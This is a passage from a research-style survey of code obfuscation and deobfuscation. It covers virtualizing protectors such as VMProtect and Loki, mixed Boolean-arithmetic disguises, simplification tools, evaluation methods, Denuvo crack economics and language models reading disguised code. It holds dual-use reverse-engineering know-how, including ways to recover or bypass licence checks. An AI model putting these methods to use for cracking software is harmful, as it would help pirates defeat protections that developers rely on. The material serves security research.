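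The loop should also cause problems for tools that track input dependence only through direct calculations. With an input of 12, the trace shows twelve additions of 1 to a number that starts at 0. None of them uses *x* directly, so such a tool would record *t* as the constant 12 and miss its dependence on the input.

For would barely protect the 8-bit licence check, because a single byte of input gives only 256 paths. A developer can add fake inputs to create more paths, but tools that delete irrelevant code can remove these inputs because they don't affect the output. The optimising compiler clang also removed the simplest form of the loop, although adding an opaque predicate prevented this. A person who spots the loop can replace it with `t = x` by hand. Ollivier and colleagues suggest writing the loop in many different ways, for instance as functions that call each other, so that no single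 pattern matches every version. They acknowledge that better loop analysis could also weaken the defence, but in 2019 this was still largely an open research problem.

In 2021, *Hardening Code Obfuscation Against Automated Attacks*, by Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, still described the best commercial and academic obfuscators as vulnerable to symbolic execution and related attacks.

### VMProtect under attack in 2026

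Tigress is freely available and lets a researcher turn each protection on or off. Commercial products are less convenient to study, and the newer ones have no central `switch` statement. In *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis* (May 2026), Kim, Lee and Cho presented VMPredator, a tool for this newer design, which they tested on VMProtect 3.5.1 Ultimate.

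VMPredator relies on the fact that an interpreter can hardly avoid storing the result of every invented instruction somewhere. The tool records a run and looks for writes to the part of memory where VMProtect keeps its virtual registers and stack. From each write, it goes back to the most recent jump with a calculated destination and treats everything in between as one invented instruction. It then uses symbolic execution to find a formula for the stored value, leaving out the garbage code and decoding steps. Finally, it combines the formulas in order. VMProtect turned a program that only added two numbers into 83 such instructions, which VMPredator reduced to *x* + *y*.

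Kim and colleagues' main test used many short programs, written with the help of a language model, to check whether the recovered formulas were logically equivalent to the originals. The formulas were always equivalent for programs of three instructions. For programs of 20 instructions, VMPredator was completely right in 1,048 of 1,051 cases and took 194 seconds on average. The three errors occurred because the tool replaces part of a formula with a constant when the formula is nested too deeply.

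They also compared VMPredator with Salwan's public tool for VMProtect, using his six samples. Both tools solved all six from the traces he supplied. On new traces from the version without a central `switch`, VMPredator solved all six, while Salwan's tool ran out of time on two. Six samples are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the change in VMProtect's design hindered the older tool and not the newer one.

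VMPredator's 99.7% success rate against a leading commercial product was measured on tiny programs, and the tool analyses one recorded run at a time. If a program contains an `if`, the result describes only the branch that the run took. Kim and colleagues leave the recovery of branches to future work. Salwan's 2018 tool could rebuild all the paths of a small function, but that experiment was on Tigress. Yadegari's team recovered branches and loops from commercial products, but only as approximate graphs. None of the three experiments turned a large, commercially protected program back into one that runs.

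### What XuanJia adds to the defence

XuanJia, the obfuscator that encrypts a program's error-handling tables, came out in January 2026. Its main achievement may be that it works reliably. Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly generated C++ programs, with 678,038 lines of code in total, and every protected version behaved like its original. They also measured how much different obfuscators slow down five cryptographic programs:

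| Obfuscator | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Tigress | 42 to 247 times |
| XuanJia | 121 to 337 times |
| Code Virtualizer | 2,485 to 12,441 times |
| VMProtect | 6,696 to 36,431 times |

The 1997 estimate of a tenfold slowdown per interpreter looks very low next to the commercial figures. Part of the difference comes from added protection. According to Zou and colleagues, commercial products keep many versions of each invented instruction and add disguised arithmetic inside them to hinder symbolic execution. XuanJia does neither yet, so its speed advantage probably comes from weaker protection.

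The team tested only whether the error-handling tables resisted analysis. The decompiler IDA Pro reconstructed the error-handling structure of programs protected by VMProtect, and of those protected by XuanJia with the new feature off, but failed when the feature was on. The feature added about 37 kilobytes to each program. It closes a real information leak, but VMPredator doesn't need those tables, because it works from a recording of what the processor did.

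Zou and colleagues didn't try to remove XuanJia's virtualization, but one of their correctness tests used angr, the symbolic execution tool on which VMPredator is built. They ran individual instructions in angr before and after virtualization, and the resulting formulas agreed every time. Although the test covered only one instruction at a time, it suggests that XuanJia's interpreter, as of January 2026, would do little to slow an attacker using angr.

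## Disguised arithmetic and the methods that simplify it, 2007 to 2026

Symbolic execution turns code into formulas, which help an analyst only if someone can read or solve them. Protectors therefore disguise the arithmetic too, using mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions (MBA), which combine bitwise operations such as XOR with ordinary ones such as addition. Programmers had long used single tricks of this kind to save instructions. In 2007, Zhou, Main, Gu and Johnson published a systematic way to generate them. A simple example is

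*x* + *y* = (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*),

where AND gives a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1. The right-hand side is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, as it should be. The formula is really column addition: XOR adds each column without carrying, AND finds the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left.

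Applied to the addition in the licence check, the identity gives

((*x* XOR 90) XOR 7) + 2((*x* XOR 90) AND 7) = 100.

The check still accepts 7, because 93 XOR 7 is 90, 93 AND 7 is 5, and 90 + 2 × 5 is 100. An obfuscator can then keep rewriting any part of the result with other identities. *Augmenting Search-based Program Synthesis with Local Inference Rules to Improve Black-box Deobfuscation* (Attias, Bellec and colleagues, 2025) discusses a formula from Snapchat that multiplies a number of seconds by 1,000. The disguised formula has 306 parts, counting every operator, variable and constant.

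### Why algebra and solvers struggle

Rules of school algebra such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac* fail when an expression mixes arithmetic with bitwise operations. For instance, (1 + 1) AND 1 is 0, because 2 ends in a 0 in binary, but (1 AND 1) + (1 AND 1) is 2. Tools that simplify Boolean logic can treat each bit separately, but that does not work for addition, which carries from one bit to the next.

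A solver that works bit by bit can handle both arithmetic and bitwise operations, but each addition becomes a chain of carries across 32 or 64 bits. To prove that two formulas are equal, the solver must show that no input makes them differ, and a good disguise leaves few matching parts to cancel. In *MBA-Blast*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave the solver Z3 a disguised formula and its original, and after five hours Z3 had not confirmed that they were equal.

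### Guessing the formula from its results

Program synthesis works without analyzing the disguised formula. The analyst runs the code on sample inputs, records the outputs, and has a tool search for a short formula that gives the same results. Because the search uses only those inputs and outputs, a disguise with 300 operations is no harder than one with three.

Blazytko, Contag and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach to deobfuscation in *Syntia*. Their tool uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds formulas piece by piece and spends more time on partial formulas that have led to good results. It worked out more than 94% of the arithmetic instructions in the interpreters of VMProtect and Themida. According to the team's white paper, also called *Syntia*, the tool also recovered 489 of 500 random formulas disguised with mixed Boolean-arithmetic.

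Xyntia, which Menguy, Bardin and colleagues presented in *Search-Based Local Black-Box Deobfuscation* in 2021, replaced the tree with a simpler local search. It keeps one candidate formula, changes it at random, and keeps the change if the outputs get closer to the recorded ones. After too many failures it accepts any change, to escape a dead end. Suppose the code turns the inputs (2, 2), (10, 13) and (16, 3) into 4, 23 and 19. With a simple error score, the search might go like this:

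| Candidate | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2, 10, 16 | 18 |
| *x* OR *y* | 2, 15, 19 | 10 |
| *x* + *y* | 4, 23, 19 | 0 |

(OR gives a 1 wherever at least one of the numbers has a 1.)

Synthesis works well only when the formula it has to find is short. With three variables and six operations, there are 54 possible formulas with one operation, 17,496 with three and 314,928 with four. In *Loki*, Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2022) ran Syntia on 10,000 random formulas of each length. It recovered only about half of those with seven parts, and a smaller share of longer ones. Synthesis therefore suits the instructions of a virtual machine, which usually do one small thing each. An analyst still has to pick out a suitable piece of code and identify its inputs and outputs.

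### Why a formula that fits every sample can be wrong

Suppose the only samples are (1, 2), which gives 3, and (4, 8), which gives 12. The formulas *x* + *y*, *x* OR *y* and *x* XOR *y* all fit, because the binary forms of the numbers in each pair have no 1s in the same place. A third sample with the inputs (5, 3) would distinguish the formulas, which give 8, 7 and 6 respectively.

Random samples soon expose mistakes like this one, but they usually miss rare exceptions. If some code returns *x* + *y* except when *x* equals one secret 32-bit number, 100 random samples have about a 1 in 43 million chance of including that number. Similarly, if a licence check uses a realistically long number, a synthesis tool would sample only rejections and produce a program that rejects everything.

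Syntia uses 50 samples and Xyntia uses 100, mixing random values with special ones such as 0, 1 and −1. When Liu and colleagues tested Syntia on 62 disguised formulas from earlier publications, three of its answers were wrong.

To be certain, an analyst can use a solver to search for an input on which the two formulas differ. If the solver shows that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. With two 8-bit inputs, a computer can try all 65,536 pairs, but two 64-bit inputs have too many pairs to try, so the analyst needs the solver. The solver must then analyze the disguised formula, which synthesis was meant to avoid, and it may run out of time.

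### Identifying a formula from single bits

For a large class of disguises there is a much better method, which finds the answer and proves it at once. A linear expression is a sum of bitwise terms, each multiplied by a constant, such as (*x* OR *y*) + (*x* AND *y*). With two variables, four calculations on single bits are enough to identify it:

| *x* | *y* | *x* OR *y* | *x* AND *y* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
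| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The plain sum *x* + *y* also gives 0, 1, 1, 2, so the two expressions are equal for numbers of any length.

This works because bitwise operations treat each position separately. In the earlier example, 5 and 3 are 101 and 011 in binary. The rightmost bits are 1 and 1, for which the table gives 2. The middle bits are 0 and 1, which give 1, and the leftmost bits are 1 and 0, which also give 1. These positions are worth 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The calculation would be the same for any other linear expression with the same table.

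The table also supplies the simplified formula. If its four values are 0, *b*, *c* and *d*, the expression equals

*cx* + *by* + (*d* − *b* − *c*)(*x* AND *y*).

If the values in the table are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the last term disappears, leaving *x* + *y*. If the first value isn't 0, the formula also needs a constant. Each extra variable doubles the size of the table.

Zhou and colleagues had used such tables to create disguises. They combined bitwise terms so that every value in the table was 0. The combination was then 0 for longer numbers too, so adding it to any formula left the result unchanged. They said it was plainly true that, conversely, any such combination equal to 0 for long numbers has a table of zeros. Eyrolles, who wrote the first full-length thesis on simplifying these expressions, could not prove this. Liu and colleagues proved it by setting every variable to either all 0s or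 all 1s. Each of the *n* bit positions then contributes the same value *e*, so the total is (2*ⁿ* − 1)*e*. Since 2*ⁿ* − 1 is odd, this can be 0 in wrapping arithmetic only if *e* is 0. An analyst can therefore always recover the simple form of a linear disguise from its table.

Their tool, MBA-Blast, simplified all 62 published formulas correctly, averaging 0.009 seconds per formula compared with 8.9 for Syntia. It also solved all 10,000 formulas in a larger set, averaging less than 0.1 seconds each. Liu and colleagues had generated this set by adding multiples of known linear identities, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the tool would do on other kinds of formula. But linear disguises were common, and Liu and colleagues say their work prompted Hex-Rays to write a plug-in for its disassembler, IDA Pro.

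### Products and constants

The single-bit method fails on multiplication. On single bits, *x* × *y* and *x* AND *y* have the same table, 0, 0, 0, 1, but 5 × 3 is 15 and 5 AND 3 is 1. Multiplication combines bits from different positions, and the table covers only one position at a time.

Constants inside bitwise operations cause a milder problem. In the licence check, *x* XOR 90 flips the bits of *x* where 90 has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so one table can't describe every bit position. A tool can group the positions by the constant's bits and treat each group separately. *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (Skees, 2024) extended the algebraic approach to such expressions.

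Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022) had meanwhile built SiMBA, a more effective simplifier for linear expressions. They worked at Denuvo, which sells copy protection for games and so had an interest in knowing which disguises no longer worked. Their next tool, GAMBA, described in *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2023), also simplifies expressions with products.

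### Loki, a defence against several attacks at once

Blazytko, who had led the work on Syntia, also helped build Loki, a defence against it. He and the rest of Schloegel's team argued that earlier protections each blocked one kind of attack, so an attacker could switch to another. Loki is a virtualizing obfuscator that combines three measures inside each instruction of its interpreter.

One is to merge several unrelated operations, and use a key *k* to select the one the program needs. An instruction that can add or subtract might calculate

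*e*₀(*k*)(*x* + *y*) + *e*₁(*k*)(*x* − *y*),

where *e*₀(*k*) is 1 for one key and 0 for the other, and *e*₁(*k*) is the reverse. Both operations run every time, so an analyst can't discard one merely because it never executes. Loki merges three to five operations in this way. Some keys are factors of a large number, so that a solver trying to find them has to factor it.

Loki then disguises everything with mixed Boolean-arithmetic. Schloegel and colleagues found that Tigress used only 16 different disguises in 7,000 instructions, so an attacker could remove them all with 16 rules. Loki produced 5,482 different disguises in the same number of instructions. It rewrites each formula 20 to 30 times, using a library of 843,467 expressions that a solver has sorted into groups of proven equivalents.

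Loki makes the underlying calculation longer to resist synthesis. If a program calculates *d* = *a* + *b*, then *b* = *a* × *d*, then *b* OR *d*, Loki can combine the steps into the single instruction (*a* × (*a* + *b*)) OR (*a* + *b*). The shortest form of this instruction has nine parts, while each original step has three. Tigress also combines operations, but they are usually independent and have separate outputs, so an attacker can recover them one at a time.

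The team tested each measure separately, with a time limit of one hour per task. They told the attacker where the instructions and their inputs were, and in these tests also revealed the key:

| Attack | Loki | Tigress |
|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis: share of machine instructions removed | 18% | 45% |
| Symbolic execution: share of interpreter instructions simplified | 18% | 31% |
| Syntia: share of operations recovered | 19% | 68% |

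An attacker using symbolic execution without the key simplified none of Loki's instructions. MBA-Blast solved only 157 of 55,000 formulas, even though the researchers had removed constants and multiplication so that the tool could read the formulas.

Loki made five cryptographic programs 301 to 482 times slower, compared with 51 to 261 times for Tigress and 1,321 to 15,411 times for VMProtect. The disguised arithmetic accounted for about 39% of Loki's overhead. In the media player VLC, Loki slowed the function that decrypts a DVD's key from 3 microseconds to 938, adding less than a millisecond when the film starts.

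The prototype can't handle control flow, so the programs' loops had to be unrolled first. Schloegel and colleagues also did not test human analysts. But the attackers in these tests had more help than most real attackers get, and testing the measures separately probably understates their combined strength.

### Better simplifiers in 2025 and 2026

Syntia and Xyntia could use only the constant 1, so they had to build larger numbers out of ones. Neither recovered Snapchat's multiplication by 1,000 within an hour. Attias and colleagues found constants in 82% of the code blocks in four widely used software packages.

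The tool XSmir (October 2025) adds rules to Xyntia that can finish a nearly correct formula. For example, if a candidate is too low by exactly 7 on every sample, XSmir adds 7 and stops. Other rules handle multiplication and bit masks, and the search favours candidates that a rule is likely to complete. XSmir solved the Snapchat formula in 5 milliseconds. On code from the obfuscators Tigress, VMProtect, Loki and OLLVM, it recovered 76% of expressions on average, against 63% for earlier work, with two to three times fewer wrong answers. It also solved more disguised formulas than GAMBA, and almost twice as many of the hardest ones.

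Another approach is to try every formula in order of length. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow, 2026) presents SIMBA, a tool that does this on graphics processors and is unrelated to the earlier SiMBA. Thousands of parallel threads each turn a different number into a formula, test it on the samples and discard it, so memory doesn't fill up. SIMBA solved 90% of Xyntia's test set in under a second per formula. On a harder set, with a one-minute limit, it solved nearly every formula with up to 11 parts and none with more than 16. The number of candidates grows quickly with length. With five variables, 4.5 billion formulas have 11 parts, about ten times as many as have ten parts. SIMBA also can't produce formulas with constants, so it couldn't recover the licence check.

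CoBRA, an open-source tool from a security company, is designed for linear expressions as well as those with constants and products. Trail of Bits' *Simplifying MBA obfuscation with CoBRA* (2026) reports a success rate of 99.86% on 73,066 expressions from seven datasets. CoBRA sorts each expression by type, applies several methods and keeps the simplest correct result. For example, it can reduce

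(*x* AND *y*)(*x* OR *y*) + (*x* AND NOT *y*)(NOT *x* AND *y*)

to *x* × *y*, where NOT flips every bit. For 5 and 3, this is 1 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 15.

The success rate is the company's own figure, and about three-quarters of the expressions were linear, which MBA-Blast could already solve. CoBRA also started from formulas that someone had already extracted, whereas an analyst facing a real program must first find them in the machine code. Trail of Bits writes that the tool returns only confirmed results, but the user can choose to confirm them with a Z3 proof or with a check on random inputs, which can miss a rare exception. CoBRA failed on 106 expressions, all of which mixed carries and bitwise operations in ways it couldn't separate.

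Defenders have kept developing new disguises. *Scrambler* (2026) generates them with e-graphs, a data structure that holds many equivalent versions of a formula at once. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) applies such disguises to neural-network programs. It acknowledges that advanced tools can simplify the disguises in principle, but argues that the computing time and manual work required make large-scale recovery less practical. This is hard to believe for plain linear disguises, which take milliseconds to simplify once extracted, but more plausible for deeply nested ones.

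The defender's most durable option is to protect a calculation that stays long even in its simplest form. Loki creates longer calculations by chaining steps the program already performs, and a cipher has many steps to chain. The licence check has only two operations. Chaining them gives (*x* XOR 90) + 7, a five-part formula with two constants, which is the kind XSmir's rules were designed to recover.

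## How strength is measured, and what a delay is worth

Loki's developers attacked their own design in several ways before publishing it, which few researchers do. De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and code analysis and found only seven that both introduced a new technique and tested how an opponent might respond to it. The seven include the papers on Loki and the synthesis tool Xyntia.

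The idea for the review came from a 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer scientists. Most participants felt that the field lacked good benchmarks and that it was unclear how much a typical evaluation proved, but they had only anecdotal evidence. The team collected 1,491 papers, partly by searching titles for words like "obfuscation", and discarded those outside its scope, including work on white-box cryptography and indistinguishability obfuscation. They then recorded 113 aspects of each remaining paper, such as which programs the researchers protected and which attacks they tried.

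### What researchers test and what they skip

The review's abstract mentions nine challenges, but its text describes ten. The table pairs each challenge with one of the team's counts. "Goodware" papers are the 388 that neither focus on malware nor test any.

| Challenge | What the team counted |
|---|---|
| Few real programs | 90 of 305 goodware test sets contain only toy programs |
| Few shared test programs | Six papers used the only benchmark suite made for this research |
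| Little variation | About 40% of goodware obfuscation papers tested at most one protected version of each program |
| Attackers and defenders use different methods | 72 papers on analysis or deobfuscation used pattern matching, against 33 that introduced protections |
| Little use of leading commercial protectors | Three papers used DexGuard, while 19 used ProGuard, a free and simpler product from the same company |
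| Few combinations | Nine of 194 goodware papers on machine-code programs combined protections added at different stages of building the program |
| No attack | 133 of 248 goodware papers that applied obfuscation ran no analysis against it |
| Only one kind of attack | 54 of the same 248 papers tried a single method |
| Missing details | 14 of 63 papers that used the disassembler IDA Pro gave its version |
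| More attention to cost than to strength | Of the 248 papers, 197 measured cost, 97 potency and 40 resilience |

Toy programs are small, usually have a single function, and are often written only for the test. They are good enough for testing obfuscation confined to one formula, such as mixed Boolean-arithmetic. They are much less informative about symbolic execution, which becomes impractical as the number of paths grows. Yet of ten goodware papers that introduced techniques based on symbolic execution, nine used toy programs, and five of those used only toy programs.

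Testing only one protected copy can also mislead. If an obfuscator places opaque predicates at random, one copy may have a predicate inside a loop that runs often while another does not, so a researcher who measures only the second will underestimate the slowdown.

Results are hard to compare when papers leave out details or use different tools. VirusTotal is a website that checks a file with many virus scanners, and both the scanners and their versions change over the years. A claim that ten scanners missed a disguised virus therefore means little without a date, but only two of the 24 papers that used VirusTotal gave one. The 571 papers used 768 tools, and 532 of these appear in only one paper. Results are easier to compare in research on simplifying disguised arithmetic, because researchers often test their tools on the same sets of formulas.

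Some protections may look strong because nobody has attacked them in public. The 2016 survey gave high ratings to programs that depend on a special device, but De Sutter's team found ten papers proposing hardware-assisted protection and none trying to defeat it. The survey also found that simple changes stop pattern matching, which is true when a scanner looks for the original code. But a scanner can look for the disguise instead. For example, if an obfuscator inserts the same opaque predicate in 500 places, a single search can find every copy.

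Vendors recommend combining protections, but 72% of goodware papers used three or fewer, and mostly applied them to separate programs. One reason seems to be that researchers lacked suitable tools. Tigress, which lets researchers add other disguises to a virtualized program, became available around 2015. Of the 25 goodware papers that used it to virtualize machine-code programs, only two used virtualization alone. The most advanced commercial protectors are still largely missing from research because, according to De Sutter and colleagues, vendors don't allow independent researchers to test their products and publish the results.

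The team mainly recommends that researchers anticipate an opponent's next move, attack the protection as well as the secret behind it, and use real attack tools on realistic programs with several layers of protection. It also recommends creating several random versions of each program and publishing the samples, tools and settings. The team wants a shared collection of programs and a shared set of analysis tools, but not one universal test, because different protections counter different attacks.

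The review covers papers only through 2022, and 42% of them appeared at venues without a grade in the ranking it used. But the problems also occur at venues with the top two grades, where nine of 41 goodware papers that implemented obfuscation didn't measure its strength. Those papers' protections may still be strong, but readers have no evidence either way.

### What is wrong with the four traditional terms

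A researcher who follows this advice still has to decide what to measure. In 2025, De Sutter argued that the existing definitions of potency, resilience, stealth and cost were part of the problem.

Potency relies on complexity measures, and software engineers dispute whether these capture how hard even ordinary code is to understand. It is also unclear which version of the program to measure, since the attacker never sees the source code and his tools interpret the machine code differently. IDA Pro assigns each block of instructions to exactly one function, while its competitor Binary Ninja assigns a block to every function that can reach it, so the same program can get two different scores.

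The split between confusing people (potency) and resisting automatic tools (resilience) is also artificial, because analysts combine manual and automatic work, for instance by correcting a decompiler's mistakes. Some attacks fit neither term, such as using a symbolic execution tool to find a valid licence number, which is automatic but doesn't deobfuscate anything. Resilience also includes the effort of writing a deobfuscator, but once someone publishes one, other attackers can use it without repeating that work. The highest resilience rating, "one-way", means less now that machine learning can suggest useful replacements for deleted names.

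Stealthy code blends in with its surroundings, but it is still easy to find if the obfuscator inserts the same instructions every time, because an attacker can learn to recognise them. The usual measures of overhead leave out the extra work of testing, debugging and certifying a disguised program.

Collberg and Nagra had already tried to improve the definition of potency in 2009, by calling an obfuscation potent if it makes at least one analysis harder and none easier. De Sutter gives a counterexample. Suppose an obfuscation speeds up one analysis from 10 seconds to 5 and slows down another from 2 seconds to 8. The attacker's fastest option used to take 2 seconds and now takes 5, so the program is better protected. But the obfuscation isn't potent by the 2009 definition, because it made one analysis easier.

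Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and others took a more mathematical approach, in which an obfuscation is potent if it makes an analysis less precise. For example, the analysis might report that a variable lies between 0 and 10 when it lies between 1 and 5. This definition makes it possible to prove what a given analysis can no longer find out. De Sutter objects that the theory covers only analyses that never miss a possible behaviour, while real attackers are willing to rely on a recording of a few runs. The theory also focuses on whether an attack fails, although practical obfuscation can only delay it.

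### Eight replacement criteria

De Sutter proposes eight criteria, divided into 35 more specific ones. The examples below use the licence check in which the opaque predicate "*x* × (*x* + 1) is even" guards the real formula. The predicate is always true, so the decoy formula never runs.

| Criterion | Question to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the test resemble a real attack on a real program? | Counting blocks in the control flow graph is irrelevant if pirates simply delete the jump to the rejection routine |
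| Effectiveness | How much does the disguise hinder standard attacks, which people would try without knowing about it? | A decompiler shows the decoy as if it were real code |
| Robustness | How much better does an attack designed for this disguise work, and how much preparation does it need? | A tool that checks every condition with a solver finds the decoy, but someone has to build the tool |
| Concealment | Can an attacker tell whether, where and how the developer disguised the program? | The multiplication stands out in a program that contains no others |
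| Stubbornness | How hard is the disguise to remove once the attacker understands it? | Changing one jump removes the decoy |
| Sensitivity | How much do the results depend on the program, the settings and the tools? | One compiler keeps the decoy, while another proves that it never runs and deletes it |
| Predictability | Can the developer foresee such differences? | The developer can tell in advance which compiler will delete the decoy |
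| Cost | How much slower or larger is the program, and how much extra work does it cause? | Each check needs another multiplication, and programmers have to debug code they didn't write |

The distinction between effectiveness and robustness depends on what the attacker knows. A standard attack works reasonably well on most programs, so an attacker might try it first. A specialised attack makes sense only after the attacker has identified the disguise, which is one reason to hide which disguise was used. If the attacker can't tell which specialised attack to use, the defender probably needn't worry much that one exists.

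Stubbornness measures how hard a disguise is to remove once an analyst understands how it works. In the decompiler Ghidra, an analyst who knows that a condition is always true can replace the conditional jump with an unconditional one, and Ghidra then stops displaying the decoy code. A flattened program can't be restored with a single edit, because every block leads back to the dispatcher. Removing even a simple decoy is harder if the analyst needs to run the edited program, because a self-check may detect the change.

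De Sutter recommends measuring a new obfuscation's effectiveness twice, once on its own and once on top of other common protections. The second measurement shows what it adds to them. For instance, someone testing a new JavaScript obfuscation should also apply it to code whose names are already scrambled, since any JavaScript obfuscator can scramble names.

Sensitivity can decide whether a protection works. A developer might hide the number 100 in the licence check by calculating it from two variables with mixed Boolean-arithmetic. If both variables hold constants, the compiler can calculate the result in advance and put a plain 100 in the machine code. The same obfuscation could work well in the next version of the program if the variables are no longer constant.

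The framework is a more complete list of questions than the four old terms, but it doesn't provide a score. Researchers decide which attacks count as standard, and many of the answers will be matters of judgement, so two teams could apply the framework honestly and disagree about which of two obfuscators is stronger. If researchers can't justify their choice of attacks, or test no real attack, De Sutter wants them to report "efficacy" instead of effectiveness, to signal that the result comes from laboratory conditions.

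### Watching people attack protected programs

Experiments with human attackers can show whether any of these measurements correspond to real work, but they are rare. The review by De Sutter and colleagues counts 20 papers with such experiments in one table and lists 21 in another. The largest experiment had 87 bachelor's and master's students and lasted two hours. Only five of the papers describe experiments that lasted at least a working day. Professionals are expensive, and researchers can't require students to take part for weeks.

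Ceccato and colleagues came closer to a realistic attack. In their 2017 experiment, six professional security testers attacked three real mobile apps over 30 days. The apps had seven, eight and nine protections. Their 2019 paper added a public challenge, with one more attacker and five toy programs that each had one to three protections.

One task for the professionals was to extract a cryptographic key. De Sutter, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, reports that the most experienced testers skipped static analysis because they assumed the protections would make it too hard. They began instead by running the programs and observing them. Static analysis would have been simpler and would have worked on unprotected versions. The protections therefore changed how the testers attacked before the testers had found out how strong the protections were.

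Limitations in their tools slowed the testers considerably. The emulator QEMU couldn't correctly run programs with anti-debugging code, and Valgrind, a tool for monitoring programs, needed modification before it could handle traces larger than two gigabytes. The next release of a tool might remove such obstacles, so a researcher who credits the obfuscation with this delay may overestimate how long the delay will last.

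Ceccato's team also found that undoing an obfuscation is only one way to defeat it, and De Sutter thinks it is probably the hardest. Attackers often bypass the protection instead. They make a guess about the program, test it, and drop it if it is wrong. A pirate who changes the right jump in the licence check, for example, doesn't need to simplify the formula. Experiments that measure only how well a tool restores the original code are therefore poor evidence of how well an obfuscation resists this kind of attack.

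Six professionals are too small a sample for estimating how long a typical attack takes. The three apps also had no unprotected versions for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much time the protections added.

Several student experiments did include such a comparison. In one from 2014, 74 participants, mostly bachelor's or master's students, worked on compiled Java programs, some unprotected and others with a single protection. Six papers, including the one on this experiment, used the same two programs, a simple racing game and a chat client, which makes their results easier to compare. Such experiments can measure a delay, but only for inexperienced attackers and lightly protected programs, and the 2014 experiment lasted only four hours. De Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to real attacks.

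### What a few weeks are worth to a game publisher

Whether a company should pay for protection depends on how much money it makes while the protection holds, so even a reliable estimate of the delay isn't enough to decide. According to PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016), both Denuvo (the company behind the simplifiers SiMBA and GAMBA) and the publishers that use its copy protection aim only to cover the period around a game's launch. The article appeared just as news spread that pirates had cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, but the game had been released that January, so the protection might already have covered most of the period it was meant to.

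William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much a crack costs. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports his estimates of the loss compared with a game whose protection remains intact:

| When pirates crack the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
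|---|---|
| In the release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

For a game that would otherwise earn €10 million, a crack in the release week would cost about €2 million, and a crack six weeks later would cost about €500,000. Delaying the crack by those six weeks would therefore save the publisher about €1.5 million, before subtracting the price of the protection and any sales lost to people who refuse to buy protected games. Each week of delay in the first six weeks is worth an average of 2.5% of total revenue. That falls to less than 1% per week over the next six weeks, and to almost nothing after that.

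heise online's *Games* gives the average loss over the first twelve weeks as 15%, with a median of 20%. Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove the protection after that with minimal losses, and might gain customers who strongly dislike it. TechSpot accordingly calls Denuvo a stopgap for protecting sales around the launch.

Most publishers don't release sales figures, so Volckmann had to estimate revenue from other data. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new user reviews on Steam with the average number of active players, using the player counts only for single-player games. Both numbers probably rise and fall with sales, but they can also change for other reasons, which can make the estimates inaccurate. A free update may bring back people who bought the game months ago, and a controversy may produce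 a burst of reviews without many new buyers.

Pirates also don't choose games at random. If they cracked the most popular games first, or those already selling badly, comparing cracked and uncracked games would be misleading. heise online reports that neither price nor user ratings explain which games are cracked sooner, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. All 86 games had Denuvo, so comparing them shows how much a crack reduces a protected game's sales, but not how many more copies the game might have sold without protection.

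Volckmann's data end in 2022, and Denuvo may have become harder or easier to crack since then. That would change how long a publisher can expect the protection to last, but not necessarily how much each week of protection is worth. The value of a week would change if games began to earn revenue more slowly, for example through subscriptions or paid expansions.

Twelve weeks of protection would help much less with an algorithm that gives a company a steady advantage over competitors for ten years, because it would preserve only about 2% of that advantage.

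## Language models reading disguised code, 2024 to 2026

Language models could shorten the delays that obfuscation causes, because they can do some of the reading that used to need a skilled person. The exact tools described so far can prove that two formulas are equal, but they can't determine what a formula is for. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of ordinary code, so they can match a disguised function to familiar patterns, guess its purpose, and suggest variable names and a more natural structure.

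Suppose an obfuscator has scrambled the names in a program with a licence check:

```
function a(b):
    return (b XOR 90) + 7 == 100

if not a(c):
    show("Please buy a licence")
```

A solver can find only that `b` must be 7. A language model can connect the function with the message below it and suggest the names `isLicenceValid` and `licenceNumber`. These are guesses, not the original names. If the message were just "Error 4", the model would have much less evidence but would probably still suggest names.

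### Fluent code that computes something else

A solver that fails usually runs out of time, so the analyst knows it has failed, but a language model can fail by returning tidy code that does something different. Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks*, illustrate this with a function that measures the height of a tree, a data structure in which each item can branch to the left and right. The original function takes the larger of the two branches' heights. The "deobfuscated" version, which they don't attribute to a particular model, adds the two heights. It compiles and is easy to read, but it counts items instead of levels. For an item with one item on each side, it gives 3 instead of 2. For a chain of three items, both versions give 3, so a test on that tree would miss the mistake.

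Other mistakes are easier to catch because they stop the code from compiling. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-V2 recovered one program's control flow but left out two header lines and garbled a definition. After the researchers repaired the code, it compiled and behaved like the original.

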